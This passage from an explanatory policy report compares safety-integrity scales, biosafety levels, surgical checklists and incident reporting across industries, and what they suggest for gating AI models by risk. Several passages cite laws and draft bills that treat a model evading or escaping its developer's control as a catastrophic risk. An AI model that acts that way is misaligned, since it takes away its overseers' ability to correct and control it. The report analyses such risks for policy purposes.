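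The total also doesn't show who bears the loss. Suppose the dosing model gets one in 1,000 prescriptions wrong, well within the hospital's limit, but all its errors are for children, who receive 1% of prescriptions. The model then gets one in ten children's prescriptions wrong, which is ten times the limit. The hospital would catch this if it set a limit for each group, or if it applied HSE's principle that no individual should face more than a certain risk, however much everyone else benefits.

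People harmed by a failure have a particularly strong complaint when they receive none of the benefit. A patient who accepts AI-assisted dosing may gain from it, but a family that loses its heating in January has probably gained very little from the grid operator's savings on planning. HSE sets a stricter risk limit for the public than for workers for a similar reason.

### When one flaw affects many sectors

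If organisations all use the same AI model, one flaw can affect them all at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of computers worldwide, including many at airlines, hospitals and banks. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the crash as a reason to study how AI services distribute updates.

Suppose ten sectors each accept a one-in-1,000 yearly chance of losing $1 billion. If their failures are independent, all ten have practically no chance of happening in the same year. If a single flaw in a shared model causes all of them, the sectors together face a one-in-1,000 yearly chance of losing $10 billion at once. In both cases, the expected total loss is $10 million a year and every regulator has met its own limit.

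The real loss could easily exceed $10 billion, because sectors depend on each other. A hospital can cope with a blackout by using its generators, and with a software failure by calling in extra pharmacists. It may not cope with both on the same night, when neighbouring hospitals have the same problems and can't take its patients.

A shared model can also weaken local safeguards. Suppose the hospital replaces its pharmacists' check with another copy of the dosing model. If both copies make the same error about a drug, the check will miss it. In the worst case, the share of failures caught, m, falls from 90% to zero, and the hospital's permitted failure rate falls from one in 100 to one in 1,000. Even a different model may share some training data and make some of the same mistakes. Bloomfield and Rushby think that independently developed backups probably add a lot of safety, but that the amount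 is very hard to estimate.

In aviation, the FAA's fail-safe principle is that no single failure may be catastrophic, however unlikely it is. The FAA treats multiple failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. The two fatal crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX show why the principle matters. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, the aircraft's makers had not dealt with the hazard of a fault in one sensor.

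Common-cause failure is a strong argument for some kind of common gate, because a hospital regulator can't see how many banks and grids use the same model. A capability score doesn't measure this either. The best model may well pose the largest common-cause risk because so many organisations choose it. A gate for this danger would have to measure how widely organisations rely on a model and what they could use instead if it failed.

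### How do laws define a catastrophe?

American laws on frontier AI focus on very large losses. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage or loss.

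The model must also have contributed in one of three ways. It may have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Without meaningful human oversight, it may have carried out a cyberattack or done something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Or it may have evaded the control of its developer or user. The law excludes some risks, such as those from information already public in much the same form.

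Lawmakers could have chosen another number. The limit in an earlier draft of SB 53 was more than 100 people, according to a California Assembly committee's analysis. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes a similar change in New York, from 100 or more people to more than 50.

Anthropic has proposed the same figures for a federal law. Its *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026) recommends a definition in line with SB 53's and focuses on risks whose harm would be severe and "difficult to reverse". In October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill the company had been circulating in Congress. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the draft would let the government block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent. The risk would have to come from a bioweapon,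 a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, and involve either more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court.

The same threshold helps determine which risks developers must assess and report under SB 53, but under the draft it would limit when officials could stop a model. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft could make it legally harder than it is today to keep a dangerous model off the market. Anthropic has promised to rewrite the part of the draft that overrides state laws.

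A rival bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), also uses these figures but comes closer to the formula. Under the bill, a developer's safeguards are acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Neither the bill nor SB 53 sets a maximum probability, whereas HSE's limit for accidents that kill 50 or more people is one in 5,000 a year. In the formula's terms, the American definitions set a minimum for D but leave T to judgement.

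Many serious harms in ordinary sectors fall outside SB 53's definition. The cases in this table are illustrative.

| Harm | More than 50 people or $1 billion? | Listed cause? | Catastrophic under SB 53? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong dose kills one patient | No | No | No |
| The same dosing flaw kills one patient in each of 60 hospitals | Only if it counts as a single incident | No | No |
| A bank's model wrongly refuses 10,000 loans | Probably not | No | No |
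| An honest mistake in a switching plan kills 60 people | Yes | No | No |
| A model attacks the grid's computers without human oversight and kills 60 people | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The grid's two accidents kill the same number of people and differ only in cause. A financial crash could instead be excluded because the *FRONTIER Act* does not count a fall in share value as loss of property. A lending model could therefore contribute to an enormous stock market loss without meeting the $1 billion test.

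European rules also count disruption of infrastructure, violations of rights and environmental harm, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS. They should therefore cover more of the grid's and the bank's failures, though a single wrong dose would presumably still be too small to count.

Many small losses can add up to more than the loss from a single catastrophe. If 5,000 hospitals each used a dosing model at the limit we calculated, they would harm about 50,000 patients a year, at a cost of $5 billion, yet no single incident would count as catastrophic under SB 53. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that minor risks may become intolerable "when replicated on a vast scale", and a health ministry might well decide that T should apply to all the hospitals together. If the hospitals shared a limit of $1 million, each one's model could fail only once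 in 500,000 prescriptions.

Lawmakers can reasonably leave these patients to medical regulators, who know far more about drug errors than a frontier AI office would.

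## What happened when one safety scale was used in many industries?

The nearest precedent for a general AI gate is IEC 61508, a safety standard for protective equipment that depends on electronics or software. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published it between 1998 and 2000 and revised it in 2010. The IEC meant it to be a basic standard for all industries. It grades the reliability of protective functions on one scale, from safety integrity level (SIL) 1, the lowest, to SIL 4, the highest.

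The standard for "all industries" excluded a good deal from the start. It covers harm to people's health, property and the environment, so it does not cover a bank's unfair loan refusals. The 2010 edition also exempts medical equipment that meets the IEC's separate medical standards. Of our three organisations, only the grid operator is an obvious candidate for the standard.

### How engineers assign a SIL

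A protective function detects a dangerous condition and responds to it, for example by closing a valve when the pressure in a tank gets too high. Suppose that without this function the tank would burst 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years. The tolerable rate is 0.00005 bursts a year, or once in 20,000 years. The function may therefore fail in at most this share of the cases when the tank needs it:

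0.00005 / 0.1 = 0.0005

That is 1 demand in 2,000, which falls in the band for SIL 3.

| Level | Chance of failing when needed (functions needed at most once a year) | Dangerous failures per hour (functions needed more often or all the time) |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10<sup>−6</sup> to 10<sup>−5</sup> |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10<sup>−7</sup> to 10<sup>−6</sup> |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10<sup>−8</sup> to 10<sup>−7</sup> |
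| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10<sup>−9</sup> to 10<sup>−8</sup> |

The required level depends on what else protects the tank. If the operator adds a mechanical relief valve that independently prevents nine bursts in ten, the electronic function has to handle only 0.01 cases a year. It may then fail once in 200 demands, which is SIL 2, even though the tank and its contents have not changed. The relief valve raises the permitted failure rate, just as the pharmacist's check did in the hospital.

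Each level also covers a wide range of failure probabilities. A function that fails once in 1,100 demands qualifies for SIL 3. But if our tank had that function and no relief valve, it would burst about 0.00009 times a year, nearly twice the tolerable rate. Careful engineers therefore specify the required failure probability as well as the level.

These calculations work for random hardware failures, such as a valve that sticks. Software fails when it meets a situation that its programmers got wrong, and it will fail again whenever that situation recurs. Records of worn parts can't predict such errors, so IEC 61508 relies on development methods to prevent them, with stricter methods at higher levels. Its tables rate techniques from "highly recommended" to "not recommended", and one table gives the lowest rating to using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above. That entry is much older than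 today's language models, but they present the same difficulty, because nobody can work out a model's failure rate from its parts.

### What each industry changed

The standard for refineries and chemical plants, IEC 61511, stayed closest to the original. It keeps all four levels and the same bands, but under it companies should avoid relying on a single SIL 4 function where they reasonably can. Redesigning the plant, for example to store less of a dangerous chemical, is usually wiser than trusting one function to work 9,999 times out of 10,000. Europe's railway standards, EN 50126 and its companions, also have four SILs and use hourly failure rates for functions such as signalling.

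Machinery has two standards with different scales. IEC 62061 uses SILs 1 to 3, while ISO 13849, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), uses "performance levels" from a to e. Level e covers the same range of hourly failure rates as SIL 3, level d the same range as SIL 2, and levels b and c together the same range as SIL 1. Level a has no SIL equivalent. The two organisations started a project to merge their standards but later abandoned it, so one factory can have neighbouring machines graded on different scales. The machinery industry couldn't agree on one scale, so we shouldn't expect hospitals and banks to agree on one easily.

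Carmakers replaced the levels altogether. ISO 26262 has four automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs), from A to D, and engineers assign them by scoring each hazard on three things. Severity (S) runs from 1 to 3 and exposure (E), which is how often a car is in the relevant situation, from 1 to 4. Controllability (C) runs from 1 to 3, where 3 means that fewer than 90% of drivers could avoid the harm. The standard presents the results in a table, but simple addition gives the same answers:

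S + E + C = 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A

Anything lower needs only ordinary quality management. Steering that locks at speed would typically score 3 + 4 + 3 = 10, which makes it ASIL D. If the same fault could occur only in an unusual situation, with an exposure score of 2, the total would be 8 and the level would be ASIL B.

The method suits cars because a driver can sometimes brake or steer out of trouble, which isn't possible with a chemical tank. Engineers following ISO 26262 also ignore how many vehicles contain the part, so a fault gets the same level in ten cars as in ten million. That would be risky for AI because, as the last section showed, the number of uses can determine whether a loss is tolerable.

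In medicine, IEC 62304 divides software into three classes by the worst injury it could contribute to: none for class A, a minor injury for class B, and a serious injury or death for class C. The original 2006 edition had manufacturers assume that the software would fail, so they didn't have to estimate how often. Our hospital's dosing adviser would be in class C. Since a 2015 amendment, manufacturers can also take account of protection outside the software, including healthcare procedures, so the adviser might be put in a lower class because a pharmacist dependably checks its doses, even though the hospital may later drop that check.

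Aviation had its own software standard before IEC 61508 existed. The first version, DO-178, was published in 1982, and the current one, DO-178C, has five levels based on what a failure could do to the aircraft. Software that could contribute to a catastrophe is level A and must meet 71 objectives, such as tests that exercise the code in specified ways. Level D software must meet 26, and level E software, whose failure wouldn't affect safety, has none to meet. DO-178C states that a software level does not imply a failure rate. Airliners have become extremely safe under this system, which shows that an industry can achieve a high level of safety without a common scale.

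| Field and standard | Levels, from least to most strict | What the level grades | What sets the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| General: IEC 61508 | SIL 1–4 | Reliability of a protective function | Risk reduction still required |
| Process plants: IEC 61511 | SIL 1–4 | Reliability of a protective function | Risk left after other layers of protection |
| Machinery: IEC 62061 | SIL 1–3 | Reliability of a protective function | Severity, exposure, likelihood of the event and chance of avoiding harm |
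| Machinery: ISO 13849 | Performance levels a–e | Reliability of a protective function | Severity, exposure and chance of avoiding harm |
| Cars: ISO 26262 | ASIL A–D | Rigour of the work to prevent a dangerous malfunction | Severity, exposure and controllability |
| Railways: EN 50126 and companions | SIL 1–4 | Reliability of a safety function | Tolerable rate of dangerous failures |
| Medical software: IEC 62304 | Class A–C | Rigour of software development | Worst possible injury, allowing for outside controls |
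| Aviation software: DO-178C | Level E–A | Rigour of software development | Worst possible effect on the aircraft |

### Why similar levels are not equivalent

Level A is the strictest level for aviation software but the least strict for cars and medical software. People who change industries can learn this quickly, but other differences are harder to spot.

An electronic controller whose hardware fails dangerously 5 × 10<sup>−8</sup> times an hour, or about once in 2,300 years, is within the range for SIL 3 and performance level e, the highest levels in the two machinery standards. In a car, the same controller's failure rate would be five times the usual hardware limit for ASIL D, which is 10<sup>−8</sup> an hour. The rate would not affect the class or level assigned to medical or aviation software. Whether the controller qualifies for the top grade therefore depends on which standard applies,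 and none of the standards is wrong.

Felix Redmill, a British safety consultant, warned about this kind of confusion in *Understanding the Use, Misuse and Abuse of Safety Integrity Levels* (2000). He pointed out that different standards derive their levels in different ways, so the same number can mean different things. In 1994, for example, MISRA, a British motor industry group, published guidelines that set integrity levels by how well a driver could control the car after a failure. Level 3 meant the car would be difficult to control. In IEC 61508, level 3 means a protective function fails once in every 1,000 to 10,000 demands.

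Redmill also objected to treating a SIL as a property of a product. Suppliers often advertise a "SIL 3 valve", but a SIL belongs to a whole function in a particular setting. If a sensor, a controller and a valve each fail once in 2,500 demands, each falls in the SIL 3 band. But a function that needs all three will fail about three times in 2,500 demands, or once in 830, which is only SIL 2.

Maintenance can change the level too. Suppose a function has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of failing without anyone noticing, and only a test reveals the fault. On average, half the time between tests passes before someone finds it. The chance that the function isn't working when needed is therefore roughly

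failure rate × time between tests / 2

With yearly tests, this comes to 0.001 × 1 / 2 = 0.0005, which is the 1 in 2,000 that our tank requires. If the operator tests only every four years to save money, it rises to 1 in 500. The function drops to SIL 2 and the tank is four times as likely to burst, although the equipment is unchanged.

An AI model's safety grade would be even easier to misuse in this way, because a model's behaviour varies more from site to site than a valve's does. A hospital that bought a "level 3" model might believe it had bought level 3 safety, when the model's safety in use depends on the tools the hospital connects, the staff who check the answers and how often they look for new faults.

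Redmill's other main concern was that a high SIL requires demanding software development methods, but there was little evidence that software written with those methods would achieve the failure rate for that level. A team can follow every recommended technique and still program the wrong pressure limit because somebody gave them the wrong number. A buyer may therefore take the level as a measurement of how rarely the software fails, when it only reflects how much effort went into developing it. AI safeguards have the same weakness, because a company can fully implement the filters, monitoring and security that a tier requires without knowing how many attackers will get through.

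### What the industries kept

Supporters of IEC 61508 can reply that these criticisms are mostly about the levels, which are only part of the standard. Ron Bell, who chaired one of the two working groups that wrote it, explained in 2006 that it was meant to be used directly and as a basis for sector standards. On that view, ISO 26262 is a success, because carmakers discarded the SILs but kept much of the method. Engineers identify hazards, decide how much protection each one requires, then design, test and maintain that protection, and they must reassess it after every change.

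This method probably prevents more accidents than the levels do. In *Out of Control* (2003), Britain's HSE examined 34 incidents involving control systems. It traced 15 mainly to a faulty specification, meaning people had asked for the wrong thing, and seven to changes made after the system was in service. Only five came mainly from design and implementation. The sample is too small for precise percentages, but it suggests that a more reliable component would have made little difference in many of these incidents. The sepsis alarm had a similar problem, since it was best at detecting cases doctors already suspected.

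A common vocabulary also saves work. A company that makes pressure sensors can have them assessed once against IEC 61508 and supply a safety manual with their failure rates, test intervals and limits on use. Engineers at a refinery and a railway can both use those figures in their own calculations, though each group still has to work out the safety level for its own function.

Something similar has happened with AI companies' safety policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of 12 companies, including Microsoft, Amazon and the South Korean firm Naver, and finds shared components such as capability thresholds, security for model weights and safeguards on deployment. The companies use similar terms but, as we saw with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, they set different thresholds and don't all list the same dangers.

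The history of IEC 61508 is therefore strong evidence against one threshold for every sector, but only moderate evidence for one procedure with separate thresholds, because all of these industries deal mainly with physical injury. Their engineers broadly agree on what an accident is, and most of their protective functions have a narrow job, such as closing a valve or stopping a train. A lending model has a less narrow job, and there is less agreement about what counts as an accident when it is used.

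### From biosafety levels to AI Safety Levels

When Anthropic wrote its first policy in 2023, it modelled its tiers on biosafety levels rather than SILs. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and National Institutes of Health describe four biosafety levels in their manual *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories*. At level 1, staff can work on an open bench with microbes that aren't known to make healthy adults ill. Level 2 adds restricted access and cabinets that trap spray from samples. Level 3 adds stronger protection against infection through the air, such as ventilation that draws air into the laboratory. At level 4, staff handle viruses such as Ebola in sealed cabinets or while wearing sealed suits with their own air supply.

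A biosafety level grades the containment for a particular kind of work with a known biological agent, so the same agent can require different levels for different work. During the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, the CDC advised that laboratories could do routine tests on patients' swabs at level 2 but should grow the virus only at level 3, because growing it produces far more virus and puts staff in greater danger. Biologists have a separate scale of four "risk groups" for agents, but according to the manual, an agent's risk group doesn't automatically determine the biosafety level.

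Anthropic's original ASLs combined these two scales. ASL-2 referred both to models with early signs of dangerous abilities and to the safeguards for them. ASL-3 referred both to models that substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, or had some ability to act autonomously, and to stricter safeguards. In 2024, Anthropic decided that "ASL" would refer only to safeguards, which brought its levels closer to the biological ones.

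The ASLs kept the numbered steps, the stronger protection at each step and the rule that containment has to be ready before the dangerous material arrives. They also kept the sensible laboratory habit of treating an unfamiliar sample as dangerous until tests show otherwise. Anthropic treated Claude Opus 4 this way in 2025.

Much of the rest has no counterpart in AI. Biologists have usually studied an agent for years before they assign it a containment level, so they know how it spreads, how many people it kills and whether a vaccine exists. The developer of a frontier model discovers many of its abilities only after creating it. The CDC's public manual also describes the hazards of individual agents, so any laboratory can look them up. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, noted that Anthropic kept a list of specific weapons-related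 abilities that would call for stronger safeguards, but shared it only with selected organisations. Secrecy is understandable for such a list, but it prevents outsiders from checking whether the company has put a model in the right tier.

A biosafety officer also knows what work the laboratory plans to do. An AI developer can't know what most of its customers plan to do, and one of them may connect the model to tools that the developer has never seen. That would be like a laboratory going from testing swabs to growing the virus without telling anyone.

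The largest difference is in containment. A level 4 laboratory tries to keep the virus inside. Anthropic similarly protects an ASL-3 model's weights against theft, but it also sells the public access to the model, so filters have to separate harmful requests from millions of harmless ones. A biosafety laboratory has no equivalent of these filters. Once an open-weight model is released, its weights are no longer contained either.

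Biologists themselves have become less attached to fixed levels. In 2020, the World Health Organization's *Laboratory Biosafety Manual* moved away from matching agents to four levels. It describes core requirements for every laboratory and adds measures based on a local assessment of the agent, the work and the staff. Anthropic has similarly given up much of its own system of levels.

### A government hazard scale for AI

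Others still want a graded scale for AI hazards. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a short policy document from November, proposes that the US government set official hazard levels for AI and the safeguards for each. It argues that nuclear facilities have hazard categories while AI has "no common measuring stick". The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Department of Energy's laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would write the scale together, using the department's nuclear hazard categories and the biosafety levels as models. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would test it against real incidents and publish it within six months.

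Federal examiners would work inside the leading AI companies, with full access to facilities and models, and check whether the safeguards match each model's level. This would fix a weakness of the company policies, which let developers grade their own models.

The document names no author, agency or member of Congress, so its origin is unclear. Its appeals to national courage suggest a political platform more than a technical report. Its reception is also unclear. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three serious federal bills on frontier AI on December 4, and this framework was not one of them. That is weak evidence of a poor reception, since the framework is an outline, not a drafted bill. All three bills would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, a power the framework doesn't mention.

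Parts of the proposal have support elsewhere. California's plans for stricter AI rules, published on November 18, also include independent monitors for AI laboratories, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress that month. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, think voters have given lawmakers a mandate to deal with AI, though the form this will take is still uncertain.

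The nuclear comparison is less helpful than it looks. The Department of Energy sorts its own nuclear facilities into three categories, mainly by how much radioactive material they hold. Under its 1992 standard, 8.4 grams of plutonium-239 was enough to put a building in Category 3, where an accident could have serious effects nearby. At 900 grams, the building moved to Category 2, where the effects could reach across the site. Category 1, for accidents that could seriously affect people beyond the site, was mostly for large reactors. Later revisions changed some of the figures.

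These thresholds have a common basis, which is the radiation dose that a person at a set distance could receive. Different materials can therefore count towards one total:

amount of material 1 / its threshold + amount of material 2 / its threshold + …

If the total reaches 1, the building is in the category. A building with 4.2 grams of plutonium-239 (half the Category 3 threshold) and 60% of the threshold for another material has a total of 1.1, so it is in Category 3 even though neither material would put it there alone.

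AI hazards have no such unit. If a model is 50% of the way to a threshold for hacking and 60% of the way to one for biological weapons, adding the two percentages produces a meaningless number. The agencies could give each model the highest of its three grades, but then a model that was excellent at hacking and weak at biology might need expensive biological safeguards. They could instead publish three separate grades, which would be more accurate but would amount to three scales with one name. The framework doesn't specify which option to use.

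It also simplifies the nuclear system by describing each category as having its own required safeguards. The category mostly determines how thorough a facility's safety analysis has to be, and the analysis then determines which safeguards that facility needs. Two facilities in the same category can therefore have quite different safeguards. An AI scale that worked this way would be more flexible than a fixed list, but it would demand much more of the examiners, who would have to judge each company's analysis.

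Six months is a short time for all of this. In 1985 the IEC set up a group to consider a general standard for programmable safety systems, and the first parts of IEC 61508 appeared 13 years later. AI is changing too fast to wait that long. Officials could start with hacking, for which tests and real incidents already exist. A scale for loss of control would be much harder to test against real incidents, because the worst cases it is supposed to prevent haven't happened.

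Even supporters of the common scale don't rely on it for everything. For AI in high-risk military and intelligence missions, the framework adds separate rules modelled on those for weapons, including documented risk assessments and independent tests before deployment. It proposes nothing similar for hospitals, banks or the power grid.

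## Do safety practices still work when they move to another sector?

Industries borrow both safety scales and safety practices from one another. Hospitals have borrowed several practices, and because hospitals count deaths and infections, researchers could often compare the figures from before and after each change.

### Checklists in the operating theatre

Pilots have used checklists since 1935, when a prototype American bomber crashed because its crew took off without releasing a lock on the controls. Airline checklists now have a lot of support: crews rehearse them in simulators, and an examiner can fail a pilot who skips one. Airlines also train junior crew to challenge their captains, a reform that followed a series of accidents in the 1970s. *Checklists as a central part of surgical safety culture* (2022) includes those accidents in the background to surgical checklists.

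The World Health Organization (WHO) launched a 19-item surgical checklist in 2008. Staff go through part of it aloud before the anaesthetic, part before the first cut and the rest before the patient leaves the theatre. They confirm the patient's identity and the planned operation, check whether the patient has had antibiotics, count the sponges and introduce themselves by name.

Haynes and colleagues (2009) tested the checklist in eight hospitals in eight countries, including Tanzania, India, England and the United States. *Systematic review of safety checklists for use by medical care teams* reports that the share of patients with a major complication fell from 11.0% to 7.0%. Deaths fell by almost half. Health services adopted the checklist quickly. The agency responsible for patient safety told every hospital in England and Wales to use it by February 2010, according to *WHO Surgical Checklist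 and Its Practical Application in Plastic Surgery*.

Urbach and colleagues (2014) compared 101 hospitals in Ontario during the three months before and the three months after each adopted a surgical checklist, and found almost no change. Their study was the largest of the 13 in *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, a 2024 review.

| | Haynes and colleagues | Urbach and colleagues |
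|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8, in eight countries | 101, in Ontario |
| Patients or operations before | 3,733 | 109,341 |
| Patients or operations after | 3,955 | 106,360 |
| Deaths | 1.5% to 0.8% | 0.71% to 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0% to 7.0% | 3.86% to 3.82% |
| Who introduced the checklist | Local teams working with the researchers | Each hospital, which had to publish how often it used the checklist |

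Weak study design may explain part of the difference. Neither study had a comparison group, so anything else that changed at the same time could have affected the results. One hospital in the Philippines also had a large effect on the 2009 figures, although it treated fewer than a tenth of the patients. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a 2016 review of 25 studies, reports that complications there fell from 21.4% to 5.5%. Without that hospital, the overall fall would have been much smaller but still worthwhile, from roughly 9.9% to 7.1%.

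A study with a better design also found a benefit. Haugen and colleagues (2015) introduced the checklist to surgical departments at two Norwegian hospitals in random order, and complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. The Ontario result is consistent with a modest benefit but hard to reconcile with a halving of deaths, because its margin of error runs from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase. If the checklist caused the fall in the death rate from 0.71% to 0.65%, it saved about 64 lives in three months.

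Poor adoption is another possible explanation. Ontario's hospitals reported nearly perfect use of the checklist, but they were assessing themselves and knew the results would be made public. When Russ and colleagues (2015) sent observers into English operating theatres, they found that staff went through about two-thirds of the items on average, and in more than 70% of cases did not stop other work to concentrate on them. Even *Surgical checklists*, which describes the evidence for the WHO checklist as "overwhelmingly positive", acknowledges shortfalls in how hospitals put it into practice.

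Hospitals that put more effort into using the checklist seem to get better results. In South Carolina, 14 hospitals completed a programme that helped staff adapt and practise it. Their deaths within 30 days of surgery fell from 3.38% to 2.84% over three years, while deaths rose slightly at the state's other hospitals. But the 14 had volunteered, so they may have been better run to begin with. *Compliance with the World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist*, a survey of Ethiopian health facilities, reports that 17% of facilities that used the checklist recorded a death around the time of surgery, compared with 43% of those that didn't. Here too, the facilities that used it may already have been better run.

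Ontario's hospitals may also have been missing fewer safety steps before they adopted the checklist. A reminder helps only when staff would otherwise have forgotten. Suppose our hospital writes a checklist for AI-suggested doses, and one item is for the pharmacist to confirm the patient's weight. If omitting that check harms five in every 100 patients who miss it, and pharmacists used to omit it for 40% of patients, the item prevents 20 injuries per 1,000 patients. If they used to omit it for only 2%, it prevents one per 1,000. In the 2009 study, only about a third of patients had received all six of the basic safety steps that the researchers tracked, so the checklist could prevent many omissions.

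This can't be the whole explanation, because complications also fell at the English hospital in that study, from 12.4% of patients to 8.0%. Poor adoption probably matters more. The checklist seems to help when a team uses it properly, but ordering a team to use it doesn't ensure proper use. This would also fit the inconsistent results elsewhere. In a study of 45,591 patients in 28 European countries, which the 2016 review covers, countries' patterns of checklist use had no clear relationship with their death rates.

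### An infection programme moves from Michigan to England

Copying a practice within one sector should be easier than moving it to another, and intensive care offers an unusually good test. A central line is a tube that carries drugs into a large vein, and bacteria can enter along it and cause a deadly bloodstream infection. Pronovost and colleagues (2006) described a programme in which more than 100 intensive care units in Michigan promoted five precautions, including washing hands, disinfecting the skin and removing lines patients no longer needed. Within 18 months, the average rate fell from 7.7 to 1.4 infections per 1,000 catheter-days (one catheter-day is one patient with a line for one day).

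The Michigan study had no control group. But *Explaining Matching Michigan* (Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues, 2013) cites a later randomised trial in which other hospitals using the programme improved faster than the general trend, so the effect was probably real.

England copied the programme between 2009 and 2011 under the name "Matching Michigan". The first units to join had 3.7 infections per 1,000 catheter-days, and the final rate was 1.48 across 215 adult units. The units joined in four groups at different times, so researchers could compare those already taking part with those still waiting. The waiting units improved just as fast, and so did parts of the hospitals that the programme didn't cover. Infections were falling anyway, and nobody could show that the programme had added much, though the results would have looked like a clear success if they had been measured as in the Michigan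 study.

Dixon-Woods and colleagues spent about 910 hours watching staff in 19 intensive care units and interviewed 98 of them. Of the 17 units that had joined the programme, one transformed its practices, five strengthened work they had already begun, and 11 changed little.

One reason was that the precautions had already been national policy in England since 2007. A doctor at one of the 11 units said the only difference was "wearing a hat". In Michigan, the checklist had been new to the units.

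The English organisers also copied the checklist more faithfully than they copied the contact between hospitals. Michigan's units had weekly calls for the first six weeks, then all met every six months for workshops of up to two days. Each English group had two training events, and its members did not meet again. Staff in nearly every unit therefore assumed whatever they did was normal. Many also distrusted the programme because a government agency ran it. They had lived through years of infection targets with harsh consequences, and some suspected officials would use the new figures to shame them.

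Those figures could also be unreliable. Michigan's organisers asked infection specialists from outside the units to report the rates, but English units chose their own methods. Some units dismissed a high rate as bad data, while others took a low rate as proof they had nothing to change, even when they hadn't counted carefully.

A good unit would have learned little even from accurate figures. A unit with 200 catheter-days a month would see about 18 infections a year at Michigan's starting rate, enough to notice a change within months. At England's final rate it would see only three or four a year, with none in about three months out of four, so it would get less feedback.

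Staff often treated the checklist as paperwork. Only eight of the 17 units understood that staff should use it while inserting the line, and only two consistently did so. *A qualitative study of speaking out about patient safety concerns*, which draws on the same fieldwork, explains that one purpose of the checklist was to help staff challenge poor practice, but a form alone is not enough for that. A junior doctor told the researchers about inserting lines wearing only gloves, because the senior doctor did it that way and would not allow anything else.

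The transformed unit used the same checklist, but a senior doctor there insisted that the rules applied to everyone. Experienced nurses watched each insertion and interrupted if they saw a mistake, even when the most senior doctors were doing it. The unit's infection rate, which had shocked its staff when they first measured it, fell to zero.

Patients in the English programme ended up about as safe as those in Michigan, so it would be unfair to call the programme a failure for them. Two units that never joined used much the same precautions as the rest. An inspector who checked only for membership would have marked those two units down and passed some of the units where the programme changed nothing.

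### Incident reports

Aviation's best-known reporting scheme works largely because of who runs it. In 1975 the FAA, which can suspend a pilot's licence, asked pilots to report their own mistakes, and many were reluctant. The next year it handed the job to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA's analysts, many of them experienced pilots and air traffic controllers, read each report and can phone the person who filed it for details before removing their name. They then send out alerts about urgent hazards.

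Pilots also have a selfish reason to report. If a pilot unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days, the FAA generally waives the penalty. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

England set up a national reporting system for health care in 2003. It kept staff members' names out of the national database, but most reports went through the hospital's own system first, so a nurse who reported a mistake was usually telling her employer. No rule required a hospital, professional regulator or court to treat her more leniently for reporting. A 2005 American law keeps many reports confidential if hospitals send them to approved safety organisations, but it doesn't waive penalties for the mistake itself.

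The number of reports was also a problem. English and Welsh hospitals filed 135,247 reports about surgery alone in the year to March 2008, according to *WHO Surgical Checklist and Its Practical Application in Plastic Surgery*. If an expert spent half an hour on each one, reading them all would take about 40 people working full time. Clinicians at the national agency concentrated on deaths and severe harm, and most of the other reports were used only for statistics.

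Despite the many reports, staff reported only a small share of the harm. Sari and colleagues (2007) compared one English hospital's incident reports with the records of about 1,000 admissions. They found 110 admissions in which an incident had harmed the patient, but the reporting system had picked up only six of these. A rise in reports can therefore mean that care is getting worse or that staff have become more honest, and we can't tell which from the total alone.

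Nobody has run a trial of aviation's scheme, and flying became safer for many other reasons over the same years, including better engines and warning systems. So the evidence that protecting people who report prevents crashes is mostly circumstantial. It is much clearer that protection makes people more willing to report.

AI may suit this kind of reporting scheme better than most of medicine. Airlines fly many copies of the same aircraft, so one pilot's report can help thousands of others, whereas a mix-up on a hospital ward often has local causes. A dosing flaw in a shared AI model is more like an aircraft fault. If it harms one patient at each of 60 hospitals, staff at each will see one odd case, but an analyst with all 60 reports would quickly see the pattern. The scheme would still need someone able to interpret the reports, and a way for a pharmacist to admit that she approved a bad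 dose.

### Safety cases before AI

A safety case has to justify a whole system, whereas checklists and incident reports deal with particular tasks and events. In Britain, a nuclear operator needs a safety case to keep its site licence. It must revise the case as the plant changes, and inspectors can refuse permission for work that the case doesn't support.

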